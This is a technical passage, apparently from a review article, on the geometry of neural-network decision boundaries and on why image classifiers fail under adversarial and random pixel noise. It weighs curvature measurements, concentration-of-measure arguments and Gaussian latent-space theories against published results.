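The measured distances also suggest that the boundary is not a single plane. The researchers searched for the nearest boundary point, then repeatedly for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier directions. With one flat boundary, the search would end after one step, because every direction perpendicular to the first runs parallel to the boundary. With nine flat boundaries, it would end after at most nine steps. They found 50 directions for each of 100 images. In the standard network, a perturbation of length 0.25 changed the label of 98% of the images along the first direction and 89% along the tenth.

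This result is more naturally explained by error regions that bulge towards the image in many places than by an imperfect search. Such bulges would also explain the negative curvature at the boundary points nearest to the image. Curvature at one of those points would then be a poor guide to the shape of the boundary several units away, where noise usually crosses it. An imperfect search could still produce part of the result, because if the first direction misses the shortest path by some angle, the next direction can contain part of that path. But the search would have to be very poor to find 50 directions in which a boundary is close if there were only nine boundaries and all were flat.

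The paper uses these distances to judge earlier theories of adversarial perturbations. The boundary stays close throughout a 50-dimensional subspace and usually recedes smoothly between the measured directions. This fits badly with Szegedy and colleagues' 2014 suggestion that adversarial images are isolated points, and with a 2019 theory that attributed them to sharp spikes in the boundary. It fits better with the view that they fill large connected regions. These regions are large only in a relative sense, since 50 directions are less than 2% of the total, and the part of a random vector that lies in the subspace typically has only about 13% of the vector's length.

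The paper also disputes the curvature formulas in earlier work, including those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, after testing them on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal 1 divided by the radius. Some of the errors were enormous, but the average error for a formula that Poole and colleagues used in 2016 is exactly what one extra zero would cause. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, nine values would be correct and the tenth would be 0 instead of 1, giving the reported average error of 0.1, but one extra zero is harmless among 3,072 values.

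The formula in the 2017 paper leaves out the division by the length of the gradient, which multiplies all the curvatures at a boundary point by the same positive number. Their absolute sizes are therefore unreliable, but the omission doesn't change the directions in which the boundary curves around the image or bends most at that point. The paper's main findings probably still hold.

### How training changes the curvature

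Adversarial training makes the decision boundary flatter. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* found this effect both near adversarial images and between pairs of ordinary test images. The effect was smaller in random subspaces than in adversarial ones. Curvature depended much more on the training method than on the architecture or the accuracy on clean images.

Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, reached the same conclusion with a method that needs only the network's labels. The method starts from an image and a boundary point found by an attack, searches a two-dimensional slice for more boundary points, and fits a circle through them. The curvature is 1 divided by the circle's radius. The unit of length is the current distance from the image, so a curvature of 1 means that the radius equals that distance. The table shows typical values for the boundary points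 closest to the image in the main comparison, converted back from the average logarithms Sun gives.

| Images and network | Standard training | Trained to resist attacks | Randomized smoothing | Trained to resist common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.53 | 0.04–0.19 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 0.77 | – | 0.10–0.52 | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 26 | 1.2–2.2 | 1.2–2.5 | 15–18 |

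Randomized smoothing trains a network on images with Gaussian noise added, then classifies each picture by the network's most common prediction over many noisy copies. Both steps can flatten the boundary. The effect of the training is consistent with a derivation by Wiemann and colleagues, in which training with noise penalizes upward curvature of the loss around the training images. The networks that used more noise generally had lower curvature.

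Among networks trained to resist attacks, those with flatter decision boundaries were usually more resistant, but the most resistant WideResNet had slightly higher curvature than the second most resistant. Networks trained to resist common corruptions had only slightly flatter boundaries than the standard network, and the flattest of them weren't consistently the most resistant. A network can evidently become more tolerant of corrupted images without a large change in curvature.

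These values can't go into the formula for the effective margin. They have no sign, so they don't show whether the boundary curves around the image or away from it. The attack also chooses the directions of the slices, and its estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary was off by roughly 40 degrees in a check on CIFAR-10. The boundary points are also far from the images, at distances of 1 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and 30 to 40 on ImageNet.

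The figures in the table also come from targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label. Noise causes an error if it leads to any wrong label, and the boundary between the correct label and all the others bends less. On CIFAR-10, within a distance of 1, Sun found a typical curvature of 0.09 for untargeted attacks and 0.19 for targeted ones. On ImageNet, within a distance of 10, the values were 0.5 and 9.

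### What random sampling finds

If a boundary were flat and close, random sampling would almost never find it in high dimensions. Sutton and colleagues proved this for perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius s around the image. The probability that one draw crosses a plane at distance r is at most

½ × (1 − r²/s²)^(d/2).

For CIFAR-10 and a ball ten times as large as the margin, the limit is 1 in 10 million. The paper concludes that testing a network with random noise is a very inefficient way to look for adversarial weaknesses.

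The result extends to boundaries that rise and fall around a plane, if the slope is never too steep. The boundary must still be nearly flat, because over a distance s, a surface with slope L can rise by L × s, and the guarantee is useful only for images further than that from the plane. If the noise is ten times as long as the margin, the slope has to stay below about 0.1.

A second model shows that high dimension alone doesn't make random errors rare. It has two classes, each filling one half of a ball, with a flat boundary between them. In high dimensions, nearly all of a half-ball's volume lies close to its flat face. If a gap separates the halves, the chance that random noise changes a label falls towards zero as the dimension grows. It doesn't fall to zero if the halves touch, because the typical distance to the boundary and the distance that fixed-length noise typically moves a point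 towards it both shrink in proportion to 1/√d. For noise as long as the ball's radius, about a quarter of draws change the label in any high dimension. The boundary is flat in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the margin, as Φ(−r/σ) implies.

Sutton and colleagues tested trained networks by counting how many of the successfully attacked images changed label under at least one of 2,000 random perturbations. The table gives the results for test images at several noise lengths. Except on ImageNet, the networks had to tell two classes apart, and each figure is the median over several pairs of classes.

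| Images | Attack succeeds | Random, up to 2 times as long | Random, up to 5 times | Random, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Most images withstood noise several times as long as the perturbation that fooled the network, which supports the general picture. But the one-plane formula, which the paper doesn't apply to these results, predicts far fewer errors than were observed. For noise ten times as long as the perturbation, it predicts errors on about 3 in 100,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1 in 5,000 traffic sign images. Either the attack overestimated the margins, or the boundaries curve around the images.

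The attack was weak because it computed the gradient only once, at the clean image, and moved in a straight line in that direction until the label changed. This gives the exact margin for a linear classifier, but only an upper limit for other classifiers. For a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, the attack found no error even at a distance of 5, and a better search would probably have found some. The CIFAR-10 figures would fit flat boundaries if the attack overstated the margin by more than a factor of 1.6 for about 40% of images, by more than 3.3 for 2.6% and by more than 8 for 0.2%. If the boundary is flat, the attack overstates the margin by a factor of 1.6 when its direction is about 51 degrees off the shortest path to the boundary.

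Curvature could produce the same numbers. If the noise is ten times as long as the margin, a mean curvature of about 0.008 divided by the margin would be enough for random draws to cause an error on about half of the images. The results for individual pairs of classes help to compare the two causes. In the next table, σ corresponds to noise ten times as long as the average successful attack.

| Pair of classes | Average length of attack | σ | Images changed by noise |
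|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, cat | 0.37 | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| Cat, deer | 0.44 | 0.08 | 6.6% |
| Deer, dog | 0.67 | 0.12 | 6.4% |
| Dog, frog | 0.77 | 0.14 | 42.8% |
| Frog, horse | 0.83 | 0.15 | 16.7% |
| Ship, truck | 1.13 | 0.20 | 45.1% |
| Aeroplane, automobile | 1.25 | 0.23 | 40.6% |
| Automobile, bird | 1.35 | 0.24 | 42.7% |
| Horse, ship | 1.41 | 0.25 | 44.4% |

Noise changed far more images in the pairs with longer attacks. If the boundaries were flat and the attack overstated every margin by a similar factor, the last column wouldn't depend on the length of the attack, because the noise grows in proportion to that length. The other pairs of classes follow the same pattern less closely. Noise changed under 20% of images in nine of the ten pairs with an average attack length below 0.7, and over 20% in all 15 pairs with an average above 1.2.

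A boundary that curves around the image would produce this pattern, because the effect of the curvature grows with the square of the noise length, while the margin grows only in proportion to the length. Two other causes would also produce it. The attack may overstate large margins more than small ones, because a gradient taken at the clean image is probably a worse guide to a boundary that is further away. Noise of σ = 0.25 is also strong enough to push the network's internal signals outside their usual range.

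*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* reports negative mean curvature, which is evidence against the first of these causes, though the measurements come from different networks and from points close to the images. Overstated margins therefore seem to explain most of the gap, and the strength of the noise some of it. Running a stronger attack on the same networks would show how much of the gap overstated margins explain.

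On ImageNet, noise ten times as long as the margin changed the label of only 1.4% to 2.5% of the images, and the one-plane formula predicts essentially no errors at that length. This rules out strong curvature around most images, but only over a short distance. In a 224 by 224 picture with a flat boundary, noise has to be about 167 times as long as the margin to cause 1% errors. Over that distance, a mean curvature of 0.000007 divided by the margin would shift the effective margin by a tenth. Even a curvature 2,000 times as large would not have shown up in the ImageNet test.

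## Whether a Gaussian latent space describes images and pixel noise

The latent space explanation depends on the assumption that a smooth generator turns Gaussian vectors into images. Researchers have tested this assumption by measuring how close real images lie to one another. Even if it holds, it explains noise errors only if adding noise to pixels acts like taking a random step in the latent space, which it mostly does not.

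### The argument from human vision

The 2018 theorem also applies to people, so Fawzi and colleagues inferred that natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. Suppose the generator never stretches a distance (L = 1), images are on average as long as latent vectors, and people sort pictures into ten equally common categories. Half of all images then lie within 0.36 of a picture that people would label differently. That distance is 3.6% of a typical image's length for k = 100 latent dimensions and 0.36% for k = 10,000. At 0.36%, the typical change to each pixel value is less than one of the 256 brightness levels.

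People would probably not change their answer over such a small difference. Fawzi and colleagues' own generator, with k = 100, causes no conflict because its limits on the margin are large enough.

The premise that people resist small perturbations is hard to test. An attacker can calculate which change to an image affects a network most, but nobody can do this for a human brain, so people may have weaknesses that no experiment has found. Fawzi and colleagues treat the premise as an assumption and cite work on images that fool both people and networks. The assumption seems safe for changes of less than one brightness level, but much less so for changes of 3.6%.

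### How fast a set of errors grows

If high-dimensional geometry makes every classifier vulnerable, then every possible set of errors must lie close to most images. Finding one set that doesn't is enough to refute the claim for a given distance.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for such sets in real image collections. They chose a set containing about as many images as a good classifier gets wrong, then counted the test images that were in the set or within a distance ε of it. This count gives the error rate that an imaginary classifier, wrong on exactly that set, would have under attack. For attacks that may change each pixel value by up to ε, they drew boxes around the densest clusters of images and used everything outside the boxes as the set.

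*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) used half-spaces instead, choosing planes that cut across the directions in which images vary most. The table shows how much each error set grew, alongside adversarially trained networks' clean error and error under attack.

| Images, largest change per value | Outside boxes | Half-space | Trained network |
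|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

The CIFAR-10 network starts with more errors than the sets it is compared with. When Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for a set about as large as the network's, the one they found grew from 14.2% to 29.2%, still far less than the network's 53%. On MNIST, their boxes came close to the trained network, and they concluded that the network's robustness was near the best possible. The half-space result contradicts this by showing that a much more robust error set exists, which their search over boxes missed.

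Prescott and colleagues also tested both methods on artificial Gaussian data with 784 values per point, where the exact answer is known. A set with 5% of the probability should grow to 25.95% when each value may change by one standard deviation. The half-space method estimated 26.4%, and the box method estimated 89.8%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these image collections.

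However, these figures don't show that images are unlike a Gaussian. A CIFAR-10 pixel value has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a change of 8/255, which is enough to fool networks, is only an eighth of a standard deviation. If pixel values were independent Gaussians with that spread, the half-space would grow from 5.22% to only 6.7%, close to the measured 6.28%.

There may also be no training method that can find a classifier with a slow-growing error set. Real classifiers tend to fail on particular kinds of pictures rather than on everything on one side of a plane. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore considers only error sets whose labels are uncertain enough. This leaves fewer sets to choose from, so it can raise the estimate of how fast errors must grow but can't lower it.

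### What the measurements imply for a generator

The measurements also limit how smooth a Gaussian generator of real images could be. This calculation is in neither paper, but it follows from the isoperimetric inequality. If a single generator with Lipschitz constant L produces all CIFAR-10 images, an error set with probability Φ(a) must grow to at least Φ(a + ε/L) when we add all images within Euclidean distance ε of it.

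Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that grew only from 5.14% to 5.83% when expanded by ε = 0.49. This is possible only if L is at least about 8. At twice that distance, they found growth from 5.12% to 6.56%, which gives the same lower bound.

With ten equally common labels, the theorem guarantees that half of the images lie within 0.36L of a label change. If L is at least 8, this distance is at least 2.9. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, however, a perturbation of length 0.25 was enough to change a standard network's label for 98% of CIFAR-10 images. A Gaussian source of images would therefore allow typical margins more than ten times as long as those of real networks.

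Even when each class has its own generator, trained classifiers are much less accurate than the theory allows. Zhang and colleagues estimated Lipschitz constants between 10.4 and 14.5 for generators of airliners, jeeps, goldfinches, tabby cats and hartebeests, at the same 32 by 32 resolution. For perturbations of length 3.0 on ten such classes, their theory allows an accuracy of up to 80.0%, but the best trained classifier reached 27.8%. On generated digits, the limit was 97.2% and the best classifier reached 58.9%.

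### Images confined to small regions

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) uses "concentration" in almost the opposite sense to the theories above. In those theories, a distribution is concentrated if most of it lies close to every sizeable set, which makes robust classification impossible. Pal and colleagues call a class concentrated if nearly all its images lie in a tiny fraction of the space of possible images. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this sense.

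The proof uses the fact that a high-dimensional region has nearly all its volume close to its surface. If a classifier resists perturbations of size ε on most images of cats, those images must lie at least ε from the boundary of the region it labels "cat". If images are scaled to a length of at most 1, this inner part contains at most about e^(−dε) of the region's volume. In d = 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.01, that is about 5 parts in 100 trillion.

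Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small regions that are far enough apart. Small regions alone aren't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same one. In one of their examples, the images lie on a high-dimensional sphere. One class lies around a pole, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other covers the rest of the sphere. A classifier can separate the two with a plane, and a perturbation of size 0.01 can fool it on only about 10% of the class at the pole, in any number of dimensions.

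Pal and colleagues infer that photographs are probably concentrated in small regions, since people classify them robustly, but they don't measure it. The finding of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues that image classes occupy very small volumes supports this inference. Both are compatible with a Gaussian latent space, because a generator with 100 latent dimensions puts all its images on a set with zero volume in a space of 3,072 dimensions. But such concentration means that high dimension doesn't by itself imply vulnerability, which depends on where the images lie within the space.

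Pal and colleagues also point out that people make some mistakes on clean images, such as reading a badly written 5 as a 6, yet seem to resist small perturbations. This is hard to explain with a theory in which any noticeable error rate leads to errors near most images.

### As many latent dimensions as pixels

The 2018 experiments used a generator with k = 100 latent dimensions. Diffusion models start from Gaussian noise with d values, as many as the image has, and remove the noise step by step. If the steps add no further randomness, the starting noise determines the image, so it acts as a latent vector with k = d. Normalizing flows, which turn noise into images through reversible steps, also have k = d. Many diffusion systems work on a compressed version of the image, which lowers k, but it is usually still in the thousands.

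A larger k shrinks the guaranteed distance relative to the length of a latent vector, but it doesn't relax the requirement that L be at least 8, because k doesn't appear in the isoperimetric inequality. For a CIFAR-10 diffusion model with k = 3,072, the guaranteed distance is therefore still at least 2.9, about a tenth of a typical picture's length.

Such a model must stretch some latent steps far more than others. If it were linear, it would stretch a typical step by a factor of only about 0.25, the standard deviation of the pixel values, but some steps by 8 or more. This fits the fact that photographs vary a lot in overall brightness and coarse shapes but very little in most fine patterns. It also fits Fawzi and colleagues' conclusion that a high-dimensional generator of natural images can't be smooth in the sense their theorem needs.

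### Random steps in the latent space

The isoperimetric inequality is about the worst step an attacker can take. Christer Borell proved a related theorem for random steps in 1985. Fawzi and colleagues don't use this theorem, but it applies directly to their model.

Take a latent vector z and replace it with

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × w,

where w is an independent standard Gaussian vector and ρ is a correlation between 0 and 1. The new vector z′ also has a standard Gaussian distribution. If a classifier gives one label to half of the latent space and another label to the other half, Borell's theorem implies that z and z′ get different labels with a probability of at least

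arccos(ρ)/π.

A flat boundary through the origin gives exactly this value. Only the components of z and w perpendicular to the boundary matter, and together they determine a point in a plane. The direction from the origin to that point is uniformly random, and the labels differ if it falls within either of two wedges, each spanning an angle of arccos(ρ) out of the full 2π.

For ρ = 0.99, the step from z to z′ is about 14% as long as a typical latent vector, and in any dimension at least 4.5% of the labels change. With ten equally common labels, the general form of the theorem raises this minimum to 9.9%. For k = 100 and two labels, an attacker who can choose the direction of a step of the same length can change the label of at least 84% of the images.

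A changed label isn't necessarily a mistake, so this doesn't by itself explain noise errors. Because z′ has the same distribution as z, the noisy images are as typical as the originals. If we judge each image by its own correct label, the classifier's average error rate is the same with latent noise as without it, so on average the noise moves as many images out of the error set as into it.

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, 2020) tested classifiers with this kind of latent noise. They used a separate generator for each class, so the correct label stayed the same. They point out that average accuracy under the noise then equals accuracy on the reconstructed images without it. In one case, a network misclassified the generator's reconstruction of a photograph but correctly classified 82.5% of its noisy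 versions, at a correlation of 0.89.

Random latent noise leaves accuracy constant, but pixel noise lowers it, often by dozens of percentage points. Pixel noise must therefore do something that random latent noise doesn't.

### Random noise on pixels

Nearly all pixel noise moves an image away from the set of images the generator can produce. This calculation again applies standard facts about Gaussian noise and is not a result from the 2018 paper. With 100 latent dimensions, the generated images near any one image form a sheet of at most 100 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. If the sheet is roughly flat, noise of σ = 0.1 has a component of about 0.1 in each of its 100 directions. The part of the noise along the sheet is therefore about 0.1 × √100 = 1.0 long, or 18% of the total length of 5.54. The part perpendicular to the sheet is about 5.45 long.

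A good classifier could ignore most of that part. Fawzi and colleagues' modified classifier does so by giving each input the label of the nearest generated image. On a flat sheet, the nearest generated image to a noisy picture is the original moved by only the part of the noise along the sheet, so the distance moved falls from 5.54 to 1.0. The method can also work when the sheet is curved. Another generated image at a distance D from the original is closer to the noisy picture only if the noise moves the picture more than D/2 towards that image. For D = 2 and σ = 0.1, this takes 10 standard deviations. There are many other generated images, so the nearest one does change, but usually to one that is close to the original.

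In the DCGAN experiment on CIFAR-10, the VGG network's margin was about 21 times as large among generated images as with unrestricted changes. The modified classifier's unrestricted margin is at least half its margin among generated images, so it would be about ten times as large as the original network's. An image with a margin of 0.233 would then have a margin of about 2.4, which is much too large for noise at σ = 0.1 to cross if the boundary is flat.

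This ideal classifier needs a generator that can produce every relevant photograph and a reliable search for the nearest image. Defences such as Defense-GAN use the same idea. Buzhinsky and colleagues note that other researchers broke Defense-GAN by searching the latent space for attacks. That failure matters less here because random noise isn't chosen to fool the classifier.

Training on noisy pictures is a simpler way to teach a network to ignore noise. Measurements by Buzhinsky and colleagues show that this has little to do with distances in the latent space. They trained small networks, with and without added Gaussian noise, to tell women's faces from men's and bedrooms from churches. The test noise had σ = 0.8 on the scale of the networks' inputs. The table gives the latent distance to a label change as a share of a typical latent vector's length, and the pixel distance as the typical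 change per pixel value.

| Task and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under pixel noise | Latent distance | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.097 | 0.0041 |
| Faces, with noise | 96.8% | 95.9% | 0.096 | 0.0143 |
| Scenes, ordinary | 98.0% | 50.7% | 0.106 | 0.0031 |
| Scenes, with noise | 93.5% | 95.8% | 0.098 | 0.0167 |

Noise training removed nearly all the damage from pixel noise and made the pixel distance 3.5 to 5 times longer. The latent distance became only slightly shorter for both tasks, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from moving the boundary among generated images. The search used to measure these distances was imperfect and some generated scenes had visible flaws, but neither problem is likely to hide a change as large as the one in pixel distance.

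The sheet argument doesn't apply to diffusion models and flows with k = d, because their images can fill the whole pixel space. Noisy pictures therefore have latent vectors, but very unusual ones. Suppose a fine pattern varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.005. Noise of σ = 0.1 changes it by 20 times that amount, so a linear generator would need a latent value about 20 standard deviations from zero to produce the noisy picture. Thousands of fine patterns change this much at once. Borell's theorem covers only steps that lead to another typical latent vector, so it gives no error rate for noisy pictures.

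### The best case for the assumption

The latent space explanation does not account for errors under pixel noise, even if it only has to explain why the margin is small. The flat-boundary formula would then give the error rate for that margin. This is a fair reading of the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, who wrote about worst-case perturbations. But a Gaussian source that fits the CIFAR-10 measurements allows a typical margin of 2.9, at which noise of σ = 0.1 would almost never cause an error.

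Some images must still lie close to a label change. If the generator stretches every latent step eightfold, pixel noise of σ = 0.1 along the sheet corresponds to latent noise of 0.0125 per coordinate. For ten equally common labels, Borell's theorem then guarantees a label change for only about 0.9% of images, or 3.5% if the stretch is twofold. By comparison, Athreya and Rosen's ResNet-50 lost 26.5 percentage points of accuracy at this noise level.

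The strongest reply is that real networks have worse boundaries than the best possible one, which the theorem describes, though this means giving up the claim about every classifier. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, an irregular boundary can come close to nearly every point, as the checkerboard classifier shows, so modest flaws in what a network learns could leave most images near an error. The latent distances in the DCGAN experiment, 2.5 to 6 times shorter than the limit, are compatible with this. High dimension would then make a network's flaws more harmful, but the flaws and the much larger shortfall in pixel distance would still need an explanation.
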